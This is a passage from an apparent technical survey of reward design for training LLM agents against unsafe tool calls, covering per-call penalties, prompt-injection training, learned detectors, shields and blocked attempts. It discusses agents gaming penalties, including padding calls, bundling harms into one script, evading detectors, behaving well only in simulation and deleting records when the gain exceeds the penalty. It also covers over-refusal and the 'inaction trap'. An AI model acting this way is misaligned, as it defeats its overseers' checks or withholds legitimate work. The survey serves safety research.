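Penalizing each violation removes the flat spot but requires defining what counts as one. If each call counts as one violation, deleting three folders in three calls is penalized three times as much as deleting them with one command, so training would favor the single command. Counting the lost records instead closes that loophole but produces very large penalties, which distort the comparison within a group. If D had committed five violations, for a reward of −5, the advantages would be +0.85, +0.43, +0.43 and −1.71. Training would then make the deletion in B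 more likely, only because D was so much worse. Capping the total penalty limits this effect.

*Sandboxed Coding Agents* uses a bounded ratio, violations divided by one plus the number of calls, which lets an agent shrink the penalty by making unnecessary calls. Three violations in 5 calls give a ratio of 0.5, while the same three violations in 29 calls give 0.1.

A trainer can also grade penalties by severity, so that sending customer data to an outsider is penalized more than deleting an old log. Each penalty must still exceed the gain from the violation divided by the chance of catching it, and the trainer can adjust for severity only above that minimum. If deleting a log gains 0.35 in reward and the penalty is 0.2, the agent will learn to delete the log every time.

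Counted and graded penalties have a clear advantage when every episode in a group contains a violation. A single deduction cancels out in such a group, as probably often happened in Shen's late-penalty runs. If one episode has one violation and the others have three, a counted penalty at least pushes the agent toward fewer violations.

### Rewards computed from the final state

Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHazard*, use a trajectory-level penalty against prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as a comment in a database record. Software generates simulated services, such as a booking system or a hospital's billing records, each with a legitimate task from the user and a planted task from the attacker. The reward is

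$$R(\tau) = R_{\text{task}}(\tau) - R_{\text{injected}}(\tau)$$

where the terms measure how far the agent carried out the user's task and the attacker's. A language model breaks each task into conditions and writes code to check them. The code looks only at the final state of the environment, so the detector never reads the log. On a sample of trajectories, its verdicts agreed with human judgment more than 95% of the time. The trainer runs eight episodes per task and gives each a single reward, which GRPO applies to the whole trajectory.

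An agent that does nothing earns 0, and so does one that completes both tasks, the same tie as between C and B. Mou and colleagues argue that the reward doesn't encourage refusal, because only an agent that finishes the user's task and ignores the attacker's gets the full reward. This holds as long as the agent succeeds reasonably often. The final-state check also wouldn't penalize an agent that carries out the planted task and then reverses it, or one that does some other kind of harm.

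Training with the penalty cut the attack success rate of Qwen3-8B on the paper's own benchmark from 36.1% to 18.1% and raised completion of the user's tasks from 67.6% to 75.9%. Most of the drop in attack success can't be due to the penalty, because a comparison model that also had supervised and reinforcement training, but in environments without attacks, reached 19.3%. The penalty made a bigger difference on AgentDojo, a benchmark built by other researchers, where attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time against the comparison model and 18.3% against the penalized one. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, training without attacks raised the attack success rate on the paper's benchmark from 25.1% to 32.4%, while training with the penalty lowered it to 22.8%. One plausible explanation for the increase is that training on ordinary tasks makes an agent more capable, including at carrying out an attacker's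 instructions.

### All-or-nothing rules and graded scores

Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, label user requests and tools as benign, malicious or sensitive and define one correct pattern of behavior for each situation. The agent should call a tool directly for a benign request, refuse a malicious one without calling any tool, and ask for confirmation before a sensitive one. A simulated user then answers yes or no at random, and the agent must act accordingly. The reward is 1 for the correct pattern in a correctly formatted response and 0 for anything else, with no separate penalty.

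The detector looks for markers in the agent's text that signal a tool call or a request for confirmation, and a trained classifier decides whether a reply is a refusal. Neither checks what the tools changed. The paper describes computing rewards "for each step" and then a single final number for learning, so it is unclear whether the method scores individual responses, whole episodes or something in between.

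After training on threats from both users and tools, a 14-billion-parameter model handled 99.2% of the paper's own malicious requests correctly, up from 5.6%. Its score on the public Agent-SafetyBench rose only from 31.9 to 43.5. Sha and colleagues conclude that safety training did not reduce usefulness much, but this model's accuracy on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public test of tool calling, fell from 95.5% to 67.3%. The 7-billion-parameter model lost only 4 points on the same test, but about 20 on a version called BFCL-Live. One likely cause is that, on benign requests, the reward checks that the agent made a well-formed tool call, not that it made the right one.

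*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested an adapted version of this rule against a graded score. The score covers whether the agent used tools safely, passed safe arguments to them, gave a safe final response, and helped the user. For each task, a language model writes a checklist, with items such as tools the agent must not call or an order it must follow. Ordinary code checks nearly every item against the relevant part of the trajectory, and a separate model decides only whether a response is a refusal. Each of the four parts gets a score from −1 to 1, and GRPO applies their weighted average to the whole trajectory.

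The table gives each model's average risk score on four safety benchmarks, where lower is better, followed by its accuracy on the function-calling test.

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.7 / 83.7 | 54.8 / 85.3 | 37.1 / 68.4 |
| All-or-nothing rule | 24.2 / 80.8 | 26.4 / 81.2 | 24.6 / 0.0 |
| Safe-or-unsafe verdict from a guard model | 26.0 / 79.2 | 27.7 / 82.3 | 20.7 / 0.0 |
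| Four-part score | 15.9 / 79.5 | 24.8 / 82.5 | 28.2 / 71.0 |

The graded score was clearly better on Qwen3-8B but only slightly better on Qwen3-14B. On GLM-4.7-Flash, both coarse rewards made the model repeat itself or stop calling tools, and the same thing happened in two more training runs. These broken models had the lowest risk scores for GLM-4.7-Flash, so someone choosing a model on safety alone would have picked one of them.

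Averaging can make the penalty for a violation small. On sensitive tasks, the weights are 2.5 for tool use, 2 for arguments, 1.5 for the response and 2.5 for helpfulness. If the tool-use part has four equally weighted checks and the agent fails one, its total drops from 1 to about 0.85, and a shortcut could easily add enough reward to make up for that. Loye and colleagues address this by marking some checks as non-negotiable, so that failing one sets a penalty score for the whole part. But if the tool-use score falls to −1 and the rest is perfect, the total is still 0.41, the same as for an agent that is perfectly safe but no help at all. As with B and C, the two agents tie, here because tool use and helpfulness have equal weights.

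When Loye and colleagues removed one part at a time, dropping the check on the final response raised average risk the most, by 12 points. Dropping the check on arguments lowered risk by 6.2 points and function-calling accuracy by 3.8 points, so that check seems to protect usefulness more than safety. The training episodes had at most four turns, and 2,000 of the 2,353 training tasks were harmful. Spreading one reward over four turns puts much less blame on the wrong steps than spreading it over the backup agent's 20 calls, so the good results may not carry over to long episodes.

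### Comparing episodes in pairs

All of these methods give B and C the same reward when the penalty equals the value of the task. Ranking the episodes can break the tie. In MOSAIC, the training method from *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, GPT-4o compares two full trajectories for the same task, including the agent's reasoning, and picks the better one or declares a tie. A win earns 1 point and a tie 0.5. With four episodes per task, each gets between 0 and 3 points. The trainer adds a score for correct formatting, subtracts a penalty for long turns and applies the total to the whole trajectory.

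Suppose the judge prefers a clean failure to a success with lost records and ranks the backup episodes A, C, B, D. They get 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and the advantages computed from these points alone are +1.34 for A, +0.45 for C, −0.45 for B and −1.34 for D. The deletion in B now becomes less likely, but the harmless calls in B and D are still penalized along with the harmful ones.

The judge's ability to rank an early refusal above a late abort matters most when both leave the environment unchanged. For example, one agent might refuse a planted instruction immediately, while another follows it, opens a page that asks for credentials and then stops. A check of the final state would score both agents equally.

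To test whether comparing pairs helps, *Learning When to Act or Refuse* also trained Qwen2.5-7B with a judge that labeled one trajectory at a time as appropriate or inappropriate. The model trained on pairs refused 87% of harmful tasks, compared with 79% for the model trained on single labels, and direct prompt injections succeeded against it 42% of the time instead of 51%. But it completed fewer harmless tasks on the same security benchmark, 84% compared with 89%. Part of the gap may arise because the single-trajectory judge had only two labels to choose from. A judge that graded each trajectory on a ten-point scale would have made the comparison fairer.

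Ranking needs no λ, but it also has no absolute standard. When every episode in a group contains a violation, the judge still picks winners. This gives training a signal where deducting the same amount from every episode would give none, but it also makes the least harmful violation more likely. Comparing every pair takes 6 comparisons for a group of four and 120 for a group of 16. In one training run, the judge chose whichever trajectory came first about 60% of the time. Randomizing the order keeps this bias from favoring any particular behavior, but the bias still adds noise.

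The judge's instructions also determine how the agent trades safety against usefulness, and they favor helpful completion over refusal in borderline cases. Phi-4 refused 43% of harmless tasks before training and 19% afterwards, but the success rate of direct prompt injections rose from 19% to 28%. Since there is no λ to raise, a trainer who wanted to recover the lost safety would probably have to reword the judge's instructions.

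## Penalizing each unsafe tool call

Every method in the previous section gives a whole episode one score, so the backup agent's harmless calls share the blame for its deletion. A step-level penalty puts the blame on the deletion alone. Just before a call runs, software records whatever the rules depend on, such as which records the archive already holds. A detector checks the proposed call against that state and flags it if it breaks a rule. After the episode, the trainer computes the usual advantage from task reward, applies it to every token the agent wrote, and subtracts a penalty from the tokens of flagged calls only:

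$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{task}} - \lambda v_{i,t}$$

Here $A_i^{\text{task}}$ is the task-reward advantage of episode $i$, and $v_{i,t}$ is 1 if call $t$ broke a rule and 0 otherwise. In this formula λ is in units of advantage, not reward.

The detector needs the state because the same command can be safe in one state and unsafe in another. Deleting last year's logs is fine at call 12 if the agent has already archived them and checked the copies, but it is a violation at call 7, before the agent has done either. A detector that reads only the text of the command has to flag both deletions or neither.

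The trainer also has to decide whether the penalty covers the reasoning the agent wrote just before the call. If it covers only the call, training doesn't directly discourage reasoning such as a plan to delete the folder because nobody will look.

### Penalties that reach earlier calls

A penalty attached to call 7 can also count against earlier calls, because reinforcement learning usually credits an action with everything that follows it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this convention to safety with a cost critic, a network that estimates the discounted total of future costs from any state. The blame assigned to an action is then its cost advantage, which is how much the action raises that expected total.

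Suppose, for illustration, that a deletion carries an undiscounted penalty of 1, and that the backup agent goes on to delete records in 10% of the runs that reach call 5. At call 5 it writes a cleanup script that skips the archive, which raises the chance of deletion to 60%. At call 7 it runs the script, which deletes the records. An accurate critic assigns 0.5 of the penalty to call 5, 0.4 to call 7, and nothing to a harmless call 6. If only the offending call is penalized, the whole penalty falls on call 7, so the agent learns not to run such scripts but isn't directly trained not to write them.

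The critic seems to divide the penalty more fairly, but its estimates take a lot of compute and are hard to learn, which is why Shao and colleagues dropped the corresponding network for task reward. Without a critic, a trainer that simply adds up the later penalties gives the full penalty to each of calls 1 to 7, including those that had nothing to do with the deletion.

### The four backup episodes, call by call

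In the previous section's group of four, A and B finish the backup, C and D fail, and B and D each delete unarchived records once. Task reward alone gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. A penalty of 1 in the reward corresponds to λ = 2 because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which is 0.5 in this group. The table compares the two placements of the penalty, assuming a perfect detector.

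| Episode | Whole-episode penalty: every call | Call-level penalty: harmless calls | Call-level penalty: the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.41 | +1 | none |
| B | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| C | 0 | −1 | none |
| D | −1.41 | −1 | −3 |

B and C are no longer tied. Training now reinforces the 19 calls in B that helped finish the backup, discourages B's deletion, and treats C as a failure. A much larger penalty also no longer distorts the rest of the group. At λ = 20, the two deletions get −19 and −21 and every other number stays the same, whereas a whole-episode penalty of 10 made training favor C almost as strongly as A.

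Call-level penalties also help in two situations where a single deduction per episode has no effect. A second violation receives the same penalty as the first, so the agent still has an incentive to avoid unsafe calls after one mistake. And if every episode in a group contains a violation, each unsafe call is still penalized, because the trainer doesn't compare the penalty with the other episodes.

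The minimum penalty doesn't change, though. Deleting still raises the chance of finishing by 0.35, which is about 0.7 in units of advantage, so λ has to exceed 0.7 on average and be larger on hard tasks. If only one episode in a group of 16 succeeds, its advantage is $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9. If that episode succeeded by deleting records, a λ of 2 leaves the deletion with an advantage of +1.9, and training makes the deletion more likely.

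### RLVP: a rule engine and two channels

Li and Shi give the most detailed account of a penalty confined to the offending call. Their method, RLVP, described in the first section, checks each action against fixed rules and penalizes only the tokens of an action that breaks one. The checking software, which they call a rule engine, can also give a credit of +β to an action that meets a requirement, such as completing a check that a later step depends on.

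Normalizing these path signals (the penalties and credits) separately from task reward can greatly change the size of a penalty. Suppose a trainer standardizes penalties over all the calls in a group, just as GRPO standardizes rewards. With two violations in 80 calls, each violation gets about −6.2 and each harmless call about +0.16, regardless of λ, which cancels in the division. With one violation in 80 calls, that violation gets about −8.9. Under this scheme, the weight used to combine the path signals with task reward sets the real strength of the penalty, and rare violations get the heaviest penalties, as do rare false alarms.

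Li and Shi's main argument, as noted earlier, is that a group with equal outcomes teaches nothing without a second signal. They make this precise using the variance of the rewards in a group. If $O$ is the outcome, $V$ the number of violations and $R = O - \lambda V$ the combined reward, their formula for the variance becomes

$$\text{Var}(R) = \text{Var}(O) + \lambda^2\,\text{Var}(V) - 2\lambda\,\text{Cov}(O, V)$$

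When all the episodes fail, or all succeed, $\text{Var}(O)$ and the covariance are both zero, so the agent can learn only from the violations. It can usually do so, because early in training some episodes contain a given bad action and others don't.

The last term also shows a danger in adding everything into one reward. Suppose two backup episodes succeed by deleting records and two compliant ones fail. With λ = 1, all four rewards are 0, so the group produces no update even though its episodes clearly differ in safety. Keeping task reward and safety penalties in separate channels avoids this problem.

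Li and Shi tested the argument on software repair with an 8-billion-parameter model that solved essentially none of the bugs. With task reward alone, the agent took about 1.5 productive actions per episode throughout training. With a signal that credited running tests and penalized repeating a failed command or editing without testing, it reached 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another. They acknowledge that part of this rise is automatic because the signal directly rewards some of those actions. The penalized behaviors also became less frequent, which is better evidence, but the agent still fixed no bugs.

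### The Terminal-Bench result

Terminal-Bench is a benchmark in which an agent completes tasks by typing commands into a real shell. The environment flags destructive commands, such as erasing a directory or dropping a database. Li and Shi trained Qwen3-4B five times with the penalty and five times without it.

| | With the penalty | Task reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 0.66 ± 0.63 | 3.71 ± 0.52 |
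| Task success | 0.097 ± 0.060 | 0.122 ± 0.076 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |

Violations fell by a factor of 5.6. The difference in success is smaller than the variation between runs, so it could be noise or a small real drop. The agent took about three times as many productive actions, so it didn't become safer by doing less.

The experiment has no arm that subtracts the same violations from the reward for the whole episode, so it shows that a penalty works but not that a call-level penalty works better than Shen's whole-episode penalty. The closest comparison comes from a different experiment, on chains of file operations, where the agent needed twice as many episodes to reach a set success rate when Li and Shi combined the same rule signals into one total per episode. That result measures how fast the agent learned the task, not how often it broke rules.

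### Four design rules and an ablation

Li and Shi derive four rules for writing penalties.

- **Penalize actions, not lack of progress.** An agent can avoid every unproductive step by taking no steps.
- **Keep task reward as the main driver.** A penalty on its own leads to what they call the inaction trap, where the agent avoids violations by doing nothing.
- **Pair the penalty with a credit for the compliant action.** The penalty tells the backup agent not to delete unarchived records, and the credit tells it to archive them.
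- **Make the compliant action reachable and the target hard to game.** A credit for archiving does nothing if the agent never tries archiving, so they add a few scripted demonstrations early in training.

They also phase out the path signals once the agent complies reliably.

Evidence for the inaction trap comes from theorem proving with a 30-billion-parameter model. When the only reward signal was a penalty for failed proof steps, success fell to zero in all three runs. Adding a credit for progress rescued only one of three runs, while three signals without any penalty worked every time. Failed steps are a normal part of searching for a proof, so they were an especially bad thing to penalize, and the result is weaker evidence about penalties for destroying records.

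*ASTRA* (2026) set the reward to the number of solved sub-tasks divided by the number of tool calls, which discouraged calls and made the agent's episodes much shorter. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties on tool use early in training can teach an agent to avoid tools altogether.

The rule about reachability has the clearest support. Li and Shi built a task where writing to a protected file silently fails unless the agent first reads an access file and requests permission. The untrained model never read the access file, even when its instructions included this requirement, and every method that relied only on reward ended with a 0% success rate. A single demonstration raised success on new tasks to 100%.

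The ablation tests the whole recipe on varied system-administration and customer-service tasks, with five runs per version. Agents trained on task reward solved the tasks but broke the rules. Adding the penalty without the credit and the demonstrations didn't reliably produce agents that solved the tasks without breaking the rules. Only the full recipe did so consistently. Li and Shi plot these results rather than tabulate them, so it is hard to say how much each part contributes. Still, the −λ penalty alone shouldn't be expected to reproduce the headline numbers.

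### How far to trust RLVP

The Terminal-Bench agent solved about one task in ten. If a penalty reduces a capable agent's success rate, the drop would barely show up in an agent that solves so few tasks. Li and Shi say the result needs checking on a stronger model.

People also wrote the rules by hand. On the file-operation tasks, three generic rules based on whether a tool observes, changes, verifies or ends something worked almost as well as the handwritten ones. On a simulated airline service desk, generic rules did harm, because a rule to confirm before calling taught the agent to stop making risky calls at all. Rules specific to the airline's policies fixed this, but training with them still didn't beat training on task reward alone.

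Li works at Pine AI, which sells an assistant that makes phone calls for customers, and the paper presents that kind of product as the reason for the method. According to the acknowledgements, the authors specified and reviewed the work by voice, while a coding agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, did the planning, coding, experiments and writing. This doesn't make the results wrong, and the code is public, but the paper has slips that need explaining, such as a chart with three runs in its heading and five in its caption. An independent replication would be more useful than another experiment from the same team.

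### Scoring each search query

In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2026) applied a call-level signal to agents that search for information before answering. They found that these agents give harmful answers more often than the same models without search, and that unsafe queries tend to occur together with unsafe answers.

The training mixes ordinary questions, scored on correctness, with harmful requests. For a harmful request, an unsafe final answer scores −1.5, and a safe one scores 1 to 4 depending on how helpful it is. A language model also judges whether each query is safe. A safe query scores 1 and an unsafe one scores −3.5. Both scores shrink in magnitude for later queries, and the trainer multiplies the result by 0.01. It places this reward on the token that closes the query. The trainer uses PPO, which estimates advantages from future rewards, so an unsafe query can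 also lower the estimated advantages of the reasoning and queries before it.

The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of harmful requests: the Redteaming Resistance Benchmark, StrongREJECT and WildTeaming, in that order.

| Training reward | Harmful answers (%) | Answers that used search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.4 / 36.3 / 87.3 | 72.8 / 68.6 / 62.5 |
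| Full method | 6.7 / 3.3 / 15.6 | 21.8 / 4.9 / 8.5 |
| Without the query reward | 10.2 / 9.5 / 23.8 | 41.9 / 27.9 / 31.5 |
| Without the helpfulness score | 5.8 / 6.3 / 10.1 | 31.9 / 19.9 / 12.5 |
| Without either | 4.8 / 2.7 / 5.9 | 15.3 / 1.4 / 1.9 |

With the helpfulness score, adding the query reward reduced harmful answers on all three sets and made the safe answers more helpful. Accuracy on ordinary questions stayed about the same. Without the helpfulness score, adding the query reward increased harmful answers on all three sets.

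According to Zhan and colleagues, the reversal occurs because a reward for safe final answers alone teaches the agent to refuse without searching, and the query reward makes it search again. The query reward is small, but it could have this effect because, without the helpfulness score, every safe answer earns 4 whether or not the agent searched, so the extra 0.01 for a safe query favors searching. A bonus for safe calls can therefore encourage the agent to make calls just to earn the bonus. Li and Shi's credit carries less of this risk, because the agent earns it only for an action that some rule requires.

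Software that blocked unsafe queries, without retraining, lowered the correctness-trained agent's rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT only slightly, from 36.3% to 31.1%. The agent could still write a harmful answer from safe searches or from what it already knew.

### Detectors that judge one call at a time

Many rules are too vague to check with fixed code, so researchers have trained models to judge tool calls. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduced TS-Guard, a 7-billion-parameter model that takes the user's request, the interaction history and the proposed call as input. It estimates whether the request is harmful, whether the call follows planted instructions, and whether the call is safe. Its accuracy on labeled calls from three agent-safety benchmarks was 84.8% for AgentHarm, 95.0% for ASB and 91.7% for AgentDojo.

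Accuracy doesn't separate missed harms from false alarms, but both rates can be calculated from the published figures. On AgentDojo's 1,220 calls, TS-Guard caught 89.5% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged about 7% of the safe ones. GPT-4o caught every unsafe call but wrongly flagged about 62% of the safe ones, which would make it useless as a training signal. *StepGuard* (2026), which describes another call-level detector, also reports that existing detectors range from far too strict to far too lenient.

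In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) retested TS-Guard on 4,033 episodes from five benchmarks and found an accuracy of only 68.5%. Their own detectors reached 76.5% with 4 billion parameters and 77.2% with 8 billion. They also report Youden's J, the percentage of unsafe episodes flagged plus the percentage of safe episodes not flagged, minus 100. Random flagging scores 0 and a perfect detector scores 100. The 4-billion-parameter StepSafe model scored 53.0, TS-Guard 37.2, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 66.6.

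The two accuracy figures for TS-Guard measure different things. Gu and colleagues count an episode as flagged if the detector flags any of its calls, so small false-alarm rates add up over a long episode. Even so, the smaller StepSafe model interrupted 20% of safe episodes. Both teams designed their detectors to stop harmful calls in deployed agents, and a detector that is good enough for that may still be too noisy to use in training.

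Gu and colleagues compared ways of assigning credit when training the detector itself. One reward for the whole run gave a J of 39.6. Scoring each step and normalizing the scores over the whole task gave 34.8, which they attribute to the many routine safe steps dominating the update. Step-level scoring beat the single reward only when they compared decisions made at the same point in the same episode, which gave 41.2. This comparison was easy to make because the detector judges recorded episodes. For an agent that acts, the trainer would have to restore the sandbox to the same state and sample several next calls from it.

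### Can the agent game the detector?

An agent penalized by a detector may learn to avoid being flagged instead of acting safely. Li and Shi used a copy of the agent's own model as the detector on customer-service tasks. Judged against a rule engine, the detector caught every violation, and 94% of its flags were correct. But agents trained with it still committed 0.94 violations per episode and never solved the task, while agents trained with the rule engine committed 0.38 and solved it 33% of the time. Training with a frozen copy of the detector went equally badly, so Li and Shi attribute the failure to the detector's incorrect flags.

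That explanation is plausible but not well tested. A cleaner experiment would add the same share of wrong flags to the rule engine's output and see whether training still failed. The rule engine's success rate is also uncertain. Its mean of 0.33 and standard deviation of 0.47 are what three runs would give if one succeeded completely and two failed.

*SafeSearch* is a partial counterexample, since its query judge was a learned model and training with it worked. The judge was separate from the agent and larger, which may have made it harder to exploit. But the same judge model also scored the final test, so an agent that had learned to exploit its errors would have looked safe. Using a different judge for the test, or having people review a sample, would show whether this happened.

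Fixed rules avoid the errors a model can make in interpreting an answer, but an agent can find gaps in them. A rule against deleting unarchived records might not cover moving them to a temporary folder that the system empties overnight. The trainer can fix such a rule after seeing it fail much more easily than a model's judgment. Fixed rules therefore make sense wherever the harm has a checkable definition, with learned detectors for the rest.

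### Several harms in one call

The previous section's loophole, in which an agent deletes three folders with one command and is penalized for only one violation, also works for harms of different kinds. One shell script can delete records, widen the agent's permissions and upload a file, yet incur the penalty λ only once.

Agents learn to combine actions when training rewards it. In *CUA-Gym* (2026), agents that operate a computer's graphical interface went from about one tool call per turn to between 1.4 and 1.9 during training, and their episodes became 33–45% shorter with no loss of performance. *CUA-Gym* attributes this unintended change to the limit on the number of steps, which favored episodes that finished sooner. The agents combined only predictable actions, such as a series of menu clicks. A detector could still check each call in those turns separately, but a script is harder to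 check because it puts all its actions in one call.

Bundling also brings back the problem of misplaced blame on a smaller scale. If one line of a 60-line script destroys records, the penalty applies to all 60 lines.

The best solution is again to count effects instead of calls, with a cap on the total. The sandbox can log every file deletion, permission change and outgoing transfer that a call causes, and the trainer can penalize each kind of harm. This also catches an agent that writes a harmful script at call 5 and runs it under an innocent name at call 7. A rule engine that works before the call runs can catch some of these scripts by reading them from the recorded state.

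### When the penalty becomes a price

A summed penalty discourages violations but doesn't rule them out. If a violation gains more than λ, the agent does best by committing it. *CARE-PO* (2026) uses this deliberately, penalizing every tool call so that the agent makes only the calls that gain more than the penalty. That is a sensible way to reduce waste, since about 83% of the trajectories it examined contained at least one unnecessary or mergeable call. But it doesn't suit violations such as destroying records, which the company wants to prevent however much reward the agent would gain.

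In the backup task a finished job earns at most 1, so a large enough λ always deters violations. Suppose instead that the agent earned 0.2 in reward for each gigabyte it freed and lost 1 for each violation (illustrative figures). Deleting a 3 GB unarchived folder would then reduce its total reward by 0.4, but deleting a 50 GB one would increase it by 9. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) proves that if the gain from a forbidden action can grow without limit, no fixed penalty guarantees that the agent will choose a permitted one. A large enough penalty does guarantee this when the gain has a known limit. Shen's tasks come with a computed maximum reward for a compliant run, so a trainer could measure how much a violation gains and set λ above that amount.

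Another reply is to let the price rise until violations stop. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adapts GRPO this way. It normalizes task reward and safety cost separately and combines them using a multiplier that the trainer adjusts during training. *SafeDojo* (2026) applies the idea to robots, because a fixed weight can leave high-reward runs favored even when they exceed the allowed cost. A typical update is

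$$\eta \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \eta + \alpha(\bar{c} - d)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the multiplier, $\bar{c}$ the average cost in recent episodes, $d$ the allowed average and $\alpha$ a step size. The trainer no longer has to guess λ but does have to choose $d$. Setting it to zero is risky if the detector makes mistakes. If 2% of ordinary calls trigger false alarms, the average cost stays above zero for as long as the agent does anything, and $\eta$ rises until the agent stops acting.

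The multiplier also controls only an average. An agent that breaks rules in 1% of episodes can stay within its allowance while concentrating its violations on the tasks where they earn the most reward. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty that applies only when the expected cost exceeds a threshold, and it also guarantees safety only on average, not for each response.

An agent can accept a penalty in exchange for enough reward unless the training method rules out that trade. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* discusses methods that rank safety above task reward, so that no amount of reward can outweigh a violation, and methods that mask forbidden actions, so that the agent can't take them. Masking works for any harm that software can recognize before a call runs. If the backup agent tried to delete the records, the system would refuse the call and the records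 would survive. Over training, the log would fill with blocked calls like this one.

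## Deciding whether a blocked or failed attempt should be penalized

When an agent's command to delete records is blocked, the records stay intact, but the trainer still has to decide whether to penalize the attempt. An attempted action is a harmful call that the agent issued, whether or not it took effect, and an executed action is one that changed the environment. Counting only executed actions measures damage, whereas counting attempts measures what the agent would do if nothing stopped it, which is closer to what training is supposed to change.

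### Six ways a deletion can end

Suppose that the backup agent reaches a folder of unarchived records at call 7. In the simplest case, it issues a delete command, which runs and destroys the records. The only reason to hesitate over a penalty is that the detector may have made an error, such as missing an archive copy.

The file system might instead refuse the command because the agent lacks permission. A trainer who cares only about damage then has nothing to penalize. But the agent wrote the same command it would have written on an unprotected machine, and only a permission setting outside its control prevented the damage. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for software that screens the actions of computer-using agents, supports judging the attempt itself. Its annotators label a proposed action unsafe if executing it in the current state would cause or enable a significant side effect that the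 task doesn't require. However, a refused call can be an honest mistake or a reasonable request, which is the case against a penalty.

The deletion can also fail because the agent misspells the folder's name. The plan is as bad as before, but the mistyped path may match no records, so a rule that compares the call with the state of the disk detects no risk. *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of labeled agent trajectories, separates flawed planning from correct tools used with wrong parameters, and the two call for different corrections. The misspelled deletion comes from a bad plan, whereas an agent that means to delete an archived folder but deletes an unarchived one has a good plan and entered the wrong name. The misspelled deletion can usually go unpenalized, because the agent will either correct the name and be penalized on the next call or give up.

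Sometimes a simulated tool reports that it has deleted a folder that doesn't exist. The agent made the same choice as in the first case, so the penalty should normally be the same. The main objection is that a simulator may accept a command that a real system would reject, so the trainer would penalize a deletion that could never have happened. An agent that can tell simulated tools from real ones might also learn to behave well only with the simulated ones.

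The agent might delete the records, let the backup finish in the freed space, and then restore them from a snapshot. *HAS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that work with people, fails a run on action safety if any unsafe action occurs, even if the agent later corrects the final state. Shen's detector also ignores later repairs. The records were at risk in the meantime, and the restore might have failed. But if repairing the damage doesn't increase the reward, the agent has no reason to do it. Reducing the penalty after a repair would help, provided that the remaining penalty still exceeds the 0.35 that deleting adds to the expected reward. With λ = 1, a reduction of 0.3 leaves a large enough penalty of 0.7, but a reduction of 0.7 leaves only 0.3, and the agent would learn to delete the records, finish the backup and restore them every time.

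Finally, the agent might write in its reasoning that deleting the folder would be quickest, and then archive it instead. It never attempted the deletion. The trainer wants the agent to reject a shortcut like this after weighing it, and penalizing the mention would discourage that. It is more worrying if the agent planned to delete the folder and stopped only because it ran out of turns, but a detector would have to infer that from the text.

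### Why a free attempt survives training

A blocker in front of the tools will usually stop the deletion, and it may seem that the agent will then learn to stop trying. Whether it does depends on what a blocked call costs. Suppose the blocker stops a share $b$ of the agent's deletions, and that after a blocked call the agent archives the records as usual, with its usual 60% chance of finishing. Let λ be the penalty for a deletion that gets through and $\mu$ the penalty for one that the blocker stops. Compared with archiving from the start, trying to delete changes the expected reward by

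$$(1-b)(0.35 - \lambda) - b\mu$$

With λ = 1, a blocker that stops 98% of deletions, and no penalty for blocked calls, this comes to −0.013. The sign is correct, but the value is so small that an agent that tries to delete in 10% of episodes would need about 66,000 episodes to learn from it, by the earlier estimate of how many episodes training needs to overcome noise. With a blocked-call penalty of $\mu$ = 1, the value is −0.993 and the agent would need about 11 episodes.

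The situation is worse if the same rules do the blocking and the detecting, which could easily happen. Any deletion that slips past the blocker then also escapes the penalty, so λ no longer affects the expected reward. With $\mu$ = 0, trying to delete raises the expected reward by 0.02 × 0.35 = 0.007, so training slightly favors it.

Some blockers replace the harmful action with a safe one instead of refusing it. If the software responded to the delete command by archiving the folder, checking the copies and then deleting the originals, an agent that issued that one short command might finish the task more often than an agent that did the same work in six calls. Training would then make the delete command more common.

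While the blocker works, an agent that keeps issuing delete commands destroys no more records than one that has learned to archive them. But the agent may later run on a machine with looser permissions, or an administrator may give it an account that the blocker doesn't cover. The agent that learned to archive would then keep archiving, while the other would destroy records about as often as the blocker used to stop it.

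### Two ways to score a blocked action

This argument predates language-model agents and comes from research on reinforcement learning for games, vehicles and robots. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) proposed a shield, software that keeps a learning agent within a set of safety rules. They compute the shield before training from the rules and a simplified model of the environment. It can block an action that is harmless now but would make a violation unavoidable later. In their water-tank example, the limit is 100 liters, but the shield blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93, because the valve must then stay open for three seconds and the tank could overflow.

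The shield can sit in either of two places. Placed before the agent, it supplies a list of safe actions, and the agent picks from the list. No unsafe attempt can occur, so there is nothing to score. This suits an agent with a few fixed buttons better than one that writes shell commands, where the list of safe commands has no end. Placed after the agent, the shield checks the chosen action and substitutes a safe one if necessary. Alshiekh and colleagues then ask what reward the rejected action should get, and give two answers:

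- The trainer can assign it a punishment. The agent learns that the action is unsafe in that state without ever carrying it out.
- The trainer can assign it the reward that the safe substitute earned. Unsafe choices can then become part of the best policy the agent can learn, because the shield always turns them into safe ones.

Alshiekh and colleagues say that the shield must stay on after training in both cases. The first option gives the agent a reason to avoid unsafe actions but doesn't guarantee that it will, and the second gives it no reason to avoid them.

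In a grid world where a robot had to avoid a moving opponent, the only agent that found the best route was trained without penalties. It also gave the shield a ranked list of three actions at each step, and the shield ran the highest-ranked safe one. The agents trained with penalties settled on worse routes, so penalizing blocked actions can hurt performance. This result comes from one small grid and a simple learning method. The experiment measured learning speed and reward with the shield on throughout, so it doesn't show how the agents would have behaved without one.

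### Four ways to record one

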